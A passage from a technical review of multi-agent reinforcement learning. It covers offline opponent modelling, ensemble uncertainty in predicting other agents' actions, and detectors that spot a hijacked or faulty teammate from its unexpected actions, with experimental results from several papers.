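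Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse order, with real agents first and models afterwards. In theory this accumulates less error, because late mistakes have less time to grow, and it did so in rollouts of more than 15 steps. Yet the learner needed fewer interactions with the original order at both 10 and 20 steps. They suggest that real agents are more useful late in a rollout because they show the learner how others would react to unusual states, where a model's predictions are unrealistic. If so, the rollouts with the smallest error aren't always the best to learn from.

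### Learning from records of another agent

AORPO cannot run offline as it stands, because a recorded driver can't be asked how they would act in an imagined state. The closest offline study is by Wu and colleagues. Their learner has records of one other agent, the target, and may practise in the true game but not against the target. Practising in the true game introduces no dynamics error, so any gap between practice and real play against the target comes from the model of the target's actions.

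The obvious approach, training a policy against a model that imitates the target, can fail. Wu and colleagues show this with a maze in which two players race down separate corridors, and the first to reach an end wins the number written there from the other. The learner can head for 1, 16 or 256, with the larger prizes further away, and the target can head for 4 or 64. The target watches the learner and heads for 4 if the learner heads for 16, for 64 if the learner heads for 256, and otherwise stands still.

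In the recorded games the learner's side always headed for 256, so the target always headed for 64. The imitation model therefore heads for 64 whatever the learner does. The learner can safely collect 16 against this model, but the same policy loses 4 against the real target, because the real target turns round and takes the nearer prize. The imitation model correctly predicted the target's move in every recorded state, but the new policy left those states immediately.

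Their remedy, Constrained Self-Play (CSP), trains the policy $\pi$ against an adversarial model $\mu$ of the target:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\;J(\pi,\mu)+C\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log\mu(a\mid s)\right].$$

The second term makes the model imitate the target's behavior in the dataset $D$. Outside $D$, the model can do whatever hurts the learner most. In the maze, CSP heads for 1, which it also wins against the real target, and no policy could do better.

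CSP's pessimism differs from an uncertainty penalty. Nobody recorded what the target does when the learner heads for 1, so a penalty on uncertainty about the target's action would discourage that move. CSP allows it because the learner wins whatever the target does. Assuming the worst makes more sense for a rival than for a teammate, and Wu and colleagues accept that it may be unnecessary when the other participants aren't fully rational.

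They also tested CSP in a game where three predators chase one prey. The learner controlled the predators, and the records showed the prey facing either random or skilled predators:

| Recorded games | Imitation model | CSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, against random predators | 21.3 | 34.6 |
| 100, against random predators | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| 100, against skilled predators | 27.8 | 34.7 |

Self-play, which used no records of the target, scored 29.7, and training directly against the real target scored 34.3. A policy trained against the imitation model therefore did worse than one that ignored the records, and this also held on all three datasets when the learner controlled the prey. In four football scenarios with five targets each, CSP had the highest win rate or tied for it in 18 of 20 cases.

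Wu and colleagues used a single imitation model, so their results show that predicted actions should be treated with caution, but not whether disagreement among several models could indicate when. In the maze, an ensemble would have helped only if its members had extrapolated differently to the unrecorded positions.

Other offline methods use parts of this approach. Nguyen and Wellman penalise disagreement in an ensemble of dynamics models, but their program generates the other players' strategies instead of predicting them from data. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) selects a policy for working with unfamiliar teammates, but needs a list of possible teammate types in advance. MOPO's bound would suggest training an ensemble of action predictors on recorded data and subtracting their disagreement from the reward, but no study found so far does both.

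### Why an action prediction can be wrong

Such an ensemble would face difficulties that a model of a robot's leg does not. Suppose three networks predict the probability $p_i$ that a driver at a junction will yield. As before, the ensemble's total variance is the average predicted variance plus disagreement, which for a yes-or-no prediction gives

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

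Four situations give very different results:

| Situation | Predicted chance of yielding | Real chance | Predicted variance | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar junction | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Driver decides at random | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Driver yields unless in a hurry, which the learner can't see | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Driver has stopped yielding since the data were recorded | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

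Disagreement identifies only the unfamiliar junction. It should not flag the random driver, because the theory penalises a wrong probability distribution, and the distribution predicted for this driver is right even though half the individual guesses will be wrong.

This makes the choice of uncertainty estimate more important than it was in the deterministic MuJoCo experiments. MOPO penalizes predicted standard deviation, and *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* still used that penalty in 2026. If it were applied to the other agents' actions, the penalty would be larger for the random driver than for the driver who has stopped yielding, even though the model of the random driver is perfect.

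Disagreement among the networks doesn't perfectly separate randomness from ignorance either. If each network has seen a random driver only 20 times, its estimate of the probability that the driver yields has a standard error of about 0.11, so the networks' estimates will differ. They would probably agree about a driver who yielded all 20 times. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement in online team learning and notes that its signal mixes the randomness of the agents' policies with their unfamiliarity to one another.

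Hidden information looks like randomness at a single junction, but its effects differ over several junctions. If half of all drivers are in a hurry and never yield, and the rest always yield, the chance that a given driver refuses at two junctions in a row is 50%. A model that treats each junction separately predicts 25%. Its one-step predictions are right on average and the networks agree, but the rollout is still wrong. A model that conditions on how the driver behaved at the first junction could correct this.

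Some uncertainty about an opponent needs no penalty because it doesn't change the learner's best reply. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) studies poker and bargaining, where a player may reject an offer because of a private valuation or as a negotiating tactic. If two opponent strategies produce the same observations whatever the learner does, and the learner can see its own payoff, then the same reply is best against both.

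Their results also show how the models in an ensemble can all make the same error. One of their methods describes the opponent as a mixture of strategies from a fixed library. When such a mixture could represent the opponent and the learner had seen as many games as the opponent has distinct decision points, the learner lost less than 1% of what it would have lost by assuming random play. For opponents outside the library, the method was no better than assuming random play. An ensemble built from the same library could agree on the wrong mixture for these opponents.

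*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) reports a related failure in a motorway simulator, for an ensemble that predicts observations instead of actions. At the most severe setting, each nearby car had a 50% chance of vanishing from view at every step, yet the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. Haklidir's explanation is that hidden cars appear as zeros in both the input and the target, so the networks never have to predict what those cars are doing. Haklidir suggests training the ensemble to predict the full state, including the hidden cars, but has not tested this.

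The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Haklidir used disagreement to decide how closely a driving policy should follow a teacher that could see everything. This guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. It fell sooner when only 10% or 25% of cars were hidden, so the drop isn't by itself evidence of missing information.

### When the others respond to the learner

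The driver's decision to stop yielding is a rule shift, like the polished floor, so ensemble disagreement can't reveal it. The action error is 1.8 on MOPO's scale, which warrants a penalty of 16.2, but the penalty based on ensemble disagreement is zero. Such changes are normal when all the agents are learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this policy drift and notes that the recorded interactions then don't come from any one stable set of policies. AORPO adapts to the drift by retraining its opponent models on the latest actions, which an offline learner can't do.

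The learner's own policy can also cause the change. If the other agent reacts to what it sees by a fixed rule, like the target in the maze, a new policy leads to unfamiliar states, where disagreement may rise. In other cases, the agent learns from experience. Drivers who meet an assertive car every day may begin to give way to it, or to block it, in situations that look just like the recorded ones.

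The bound then needs another term. If $\pi_2$ is the recorded policy and $\pi_2'$ is the response to the learner's new behaviour,

$$d(\hat\pi_2,\pi_2')\le d(\hat\pi_2,\pi_2)+d(\pi_2,\pi_2').$$

More data and better networks can shrink the first distance, and disagreement may give a rough idea of its size. The second distance depends on how the other agent adapts, and the old records may contain no information about that. With $\lambda=9$, a response that differs from the recorded policy by 0.2 adds 1.8 to the penalty, which is more than the original penalty of 1.08.

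One way to prepare for such responses is to train against several possible opponents. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) does this by reweighting the recorded games to imitate play against different opponents. Reweighting can make rare responses common, but it can't add responses that are missing from the recorded games.

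## Detecting a misbehaving teammate from its unexpected actions

If the driver in the junction example stopped yielding, their actions would soon contradict the model's predictions, even though disagreement couldn't reveal the change. An action-prediction model can therefore act as an alarm while a team is running, much as PEDM's dynamics model does for a single robot. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presents such an alarm for teams in which an attacker may take control of one agent.

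### The normality score

The team first trains in the usual way, and its policies then stay fixed. Each agent then trains one recurrent network per teammate on 20,000 episodes of normal teamwork, so a team of ten needs $10\times9=90$ networks. Each network takes the observing agent's own history of observations and gives a probability for each action the teammate might take. Agents don't have to share their observations, but the observing agent must be able to see which action its teammate took.

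If $p_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ and the teammate takes action $a_t$, the score for that step is

$$z_t=\log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

The observer averages the scores over the last $w$ steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

If the network predicts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three actions, the most likely action scores 0 and the least likely scores $\log(0.1/0.7)=-1.95$. If the teammate takes the least likely action twice in a window of four steps, and the most likely action otherwise, the average is −0.97. Dividing by the largest probability makes the score depend on the network's confidence. If all three actions are equally likely, each scores 0 because none would be surprising. If the network gives one action a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, taking either of the others scores −4.6.

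Normal behaviour doesn't always average 0. A teammate that really does sample from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 averages

$$0.2\times(-1.25)+0.1\times(-1.95)=-0.45,$$

while a teammate that always takes the likeliest action averages 0. A threshold of −0.4 might suit the second teammate, but it would flag the first one most of the time. Each observer therefore needs a separate threshold for each teammate. Even then, the normal average can change from one situation to the next, and a fixed threshold can't follow it. The alarm also responds only to low scores, so it misses an agent that used to vary its actions and now takes the likeliest one every time.

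Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) had already pointed out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* that such thresholds are hard to choose by hand. Their test samples many action sequences from the predicted probabilities, estimates how their scores vary, and rejects the prediction if the real sequence's score would be too rare. By this method, a normal teammate in the example above would average −0.97 or lower in about 9% of four-step windows, so two such surprises are weak evidence of a fault. With the 0.98 prediction, two departures in four steps would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

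Kazari and colleagues call their method model-free because, unlike fault detection in control engineering, it doesn't require known equations for the environment and each agent's controller. Although the detector learns a model of how each teammate acts, it has no dynamics model for predicting the next state, so it is also model-free in the usual reinforcement learning sense.

### Results on four team tasks

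The tests used two StarCraft battles, with teams of five and ten units; a game of tag in which three agents chase a prey; and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid. In some episodes an attacker chose one agent's actions so as to lower the team's reward. In others it altered what that agent observed. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked episodes from normal ones, with scores averaged over the whole episode so far:

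| What the attacker altered | StarCraft, 5 units | StarCraft, 10 units | Tag | Foraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

StarCraft units have more than ten possible actions, and the networks give some of them almost no probability. An attacker is likely to choose one of these, which makes the attack easy to detect. In the ten-unit battle, where episodes last up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Tag has only five actions, and in the first few steps they are almost equally likely, so scores stay near 0 whether or not there is an attack. Detection in Tag took a larger share of the 25-step episode.

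When an attack begins partway through an episode, the normal steps before it dilute the average. A short window reduces this problem, but its average is noisier, so it needs a lower threshold to avoid false alarms. Kazari and colleagues found that this slowed detection.

When the adversary knew about the detector, attacks that were harder to detect generally did less damage, except in the foraging task. Kazari and colleagues expect the detector to struggle when one agent's observations reveal little about another's, or when the task requires such precise cooperation that a small change in behaviour does great harm. All the abnormal behaviour in these tests was hostile, so the detector may not achieve such high AUROCs on ordinary faults.

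### Continuous actions

A motor doesn't have a short list of actions. In a later paper, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each network predict a Gaussian distribution over the teammate's $d$-dimensional action, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score then becomes

$$z=-\tfrac12\,(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

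A one-dimensional action scores −0.5 if it is one standard deviation from the prediction and −4.5 if it is three away. If the predicted distribution is right, the score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. A normally behaving teammate's average score therefore no longer changes from one situation to the next.

The detector standardises each score and feeds it into two cumulative sums, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high. The second sum can catch an agent whose actions match the prediction too exactly. With four dimensions, normal scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so an agent that hits the predicted mean at every step always scores 1.41 standard deviations above the normal mean.

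In normal episodes of four tasks, the average scores were −2.01, −2.49, −4.44 and −0.51, close to the theoretical values of −2, −2.5, −4.5 and −0.5. Kazari and colleagues take this as support for the Gaussian assumption, but the support is weak because the training loss pushes the average towards $-d/2$ whatever the true distribution is. Suppose a robot passes a pillar by steering either −1 or +1, with equal probability. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so both normal actions score −0.5, which matches the theoretical value. Steering 0, straight at the pillar, gets the best possible score. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a single Gaussian may fit badly when actions fall into separate clusters like this.

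The experiments compared the Gaussian detector with the 2023 method, which divided each action dimension into intervals. The tasks were Multiwalker, in which two-legged robots carry a package together; Tag; World Comm, a larger chasing game; and Pistonball, in which a row of pistons moves a ball. In each task, one agent's actions were abnormal in one of three ways. Each entry gives the AUROC of the Gaussian detector, then that of the discrete one:

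| Task | Actions chosen to harm the team | Random actions | Slightly altered actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker | 0.996 / 0.972 | 0.995 / 0.855 | 0.674 / 0.566 |
| Tag | 0.993 / 0.948 | 0.843 / 0.893 | 0.653 / 0.858 |
| World Comm | 0.995 / 0.821 | 0.677 / 0.713 | 0.884 / 0.913 |
| Pistonball | 0.999 / 0.758 | 0.997 / 0.970 | 0.581 / 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector was better at catching the most harmful behaviour in every task. The discrete detector was better at catching random and slightly altered actions in Tag and World Comm. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a slight change can move an action into a different interval, so the discrete method treats it as a different action.

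Their results cast some doubt on their conclusion that only low-impact attacks can escape the Gaussian detector. In Tag, random actions reduced the team's reward from 101.8 to 68.1, almost as much as the most harmful attack, which reduced it to 64.9, but the AUROC for detecting them was only 0.843. In World Comm, random actions reduced the team's reward by 19%, and the AUROC was 0.677. Random actions are probably also the closest of the three attacks to the behavior of a broken controller.

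The Gaussian version needs much smaller networks. For the nine-dimensional actions in World Comm, it needs 54 outputs, while the discrete method with three intervals per dimension needs $3^9=19{,}683$. Most of the 54 outputs describe correlations between dimensions, and leaving the correlations out lowered the AUROC for random actions in Tag from 0.84 to 0.53. For example, if two motors normally turn together, turning them in opposite directions is abnormal even when each motor's speed is ordinary.

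Kazari and colleagues also tested a detector in which each agent looks for anything unusual in its own observations, without predicting its teammates' actions. It performed poorly in Multiwalker and Tag, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61, evidently because a misbehaving teammate did little to make the other agents' observations look unfamiliar.

### An unfamiliar number of teammates

Reconstruction error can also reveal a change in the team. In *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024) trained an autoencoder to compress all the agents' observations into one fixed-size code and then reconstruct them. They trained it on teams of one, two and three agents, and set a detection threshold three standard deviations above the mean training error. The detector flagged teams of four and five. In a cooking game, it also flagged a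 team in which one agent received only random noise as its observations.

Communicating through the autoencoder's code still helped the larger teams. With policies trained for four and five agents, teams that used the code did significantly better than teams without communication, and they kept a smaller lead with ten agents. The high reconstruction error correctly showed that the team was unfamiliar, but not that the code had become useless. The error also doesn't distinguish a helpful newcomer from an intruder.

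### Recognising a change of strategy

Other researchers use action-prediction errors to decide when to adapt to another agent. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) presents DriftER, which learns a model of an opponent and records whether each prediction is right. Errors can increase because the opponent is exploring, making mistakes, or has switched strategy. DriftER assumes a switch when the upper confidence limit on the error rate rises for $n$ steps in a row, and then learns a new model.

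If the opponent's mistakes are independent and happen at most 10% of the time, the probability of three in a row is at most 0.001. A few consecutive mistakes are good evidence that the opponent has switched strategies, although such runs will also occur by chance in a long game. The learner can miss a switch if its own play never leads to situations where the old and new strategies differ. DriftER keeps exploring for this reason, even after it has found a good response.

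Everett, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Switching Agent Model to handle both gradual and sudden changes in other agents' behaviour. It keeps a running total of prediction error and assumes a switch when the total passes a threshold. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, extended this idea to agents that choose their actions at random. Their method, OPS-DeMo, defines the error as one minus the predicted probability of the action taken. With predictions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an agent that follows them has an expected error of

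$$0.7\times0.3+0.2\times0.8+0.1\times0.9=0.46.$$

At each step, OPS-DeMo adds the actual error to a running total and subtracts slightly more than the expected error, keeping the total at or above zero. Because it recalculates the expected error for every state, the total tends to stay low for a normal agent, even one whose actions are quite random. The 2023 normality score does not correct for this randomness.

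Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in a game where two predators try to catch two prey. One predator periodically switched targets, and the other had to work out which prey was left for it. The second predator had a model of each of its partner's two strategies and a trained response to each, and it used the response to the strategy whose model had the lower running error. Its average reward was 90.0, compared with 60.1 for a single policy trained with a partner that switched.

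The single policy saw only the current state, so part of the improvement may come from remembering the partner's recent actions. The partner also used only strategies the learner already knew, and Mridul and colleagues leave unforeseen strategies to future work.

### A new convention or a fault

The partner in that game had done nothing wrong, but its actions stopped matching the old prediction, as a faulty agent's would. Similarly, if the two robots carrying a table have always passed pillars on the left and one starts steering right, its partner's network gives that action a very low probability, whether the cause is a damaged wheel or a new habit. Waiting to see whether the change lasts doesn't reveal the cause, because a damaged wheel may pull to the right every time. Even a new habit is harmless only if the partner goes along with it.

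Payoffs can help to separate the two cases. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, test whether the players of a repeated game are in some equilibrium, without needing to know which one. For each player and each alternative action, the test compares the actual payoff with what the alternative would have earned:

$$X=u(\text{actual})-u(\text{alternative}).$$

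It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by $1-\lambda X$ after every round. If no alternative would be better on average, the stake isn't expected to grow.

Suppose the robots each receive a reward of 1 for choosing the same side and 0 otherwise, and take $\lambda=0.5$. If both now pass on the right, switching sides would lower either robot's reward by 1, so the stake halves every round and the new convention raises no alarm. If one goes left and the other right, switching would raise it by 1, so the stake grows by half every round. With two players, two actions each and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the alarm level is $4/0.05=80$, which the stake passes after 11 rounds. A long run of successful rounds beforehand would shrink the stake and delay the alarm.

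The test detects the mismatch but doesn't show which robot caused it, since either could have corrected it by switching. It also requires knowing what each robot would have earned by acting differently. For tasks in which the state changes over time, Gauthier and colleagues consider it intractable to test for equilibrium directly. They instead test whether agents follow a specified policy, so agents that adopted a harmless new convention would fail.

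Team reward is easier to measure, but it is a slow and noisy signal. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) studied a task in which one agent learns to tell another which coloured landmark to visit. Halfway through training, they changed the colours, so the messages the agents had learned might no longer work. A detector that looked for sudden changes in the smoothed reward took 262 episodes on average to respond, and raised about eight false alarms before then. A more sensitive version responded in 52 episodes, but raised about 300 false alarms first.

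These averages come from three runs, and rewards are probably less stable during training than in a finished team. Even so, reward seems better suited to checking an alarm based on actions than to raising the first one. If actions become surprising but the reward doesn't drop, a new convention is more plausible, though a fault may not have caused damage yet.

Even when a fault is real, a detector can flag the wrong agent. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* that a healthy agent may react so strongly to a faulty teammate that the detector flags the healthy agent first. Their method uses the gradients of the agents' policies and value functions to trace the disturbance to its source, which it identified correctly in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. The method assumes that each failure starts with a single agent,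 and it needs access to the agents' networks, which an observer that sees only its teammates' actions doesn't have.

Responding gradually can reduce the harm from a false alarm. In *BE-CTDE* (2026), agents hold tokens, and an agent's remaining balance determines how much it contributes to updates of the shared policy. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the expected time to exclude a misbehaving agent is finite even if detection is imperfect. In path-finding experiments under attack, collision rates were up to 35% lower than when detection did not affect tokens. A single false alarm therefore need not exclude a healthy agent, but repeated alarms about a harmless habit still could.
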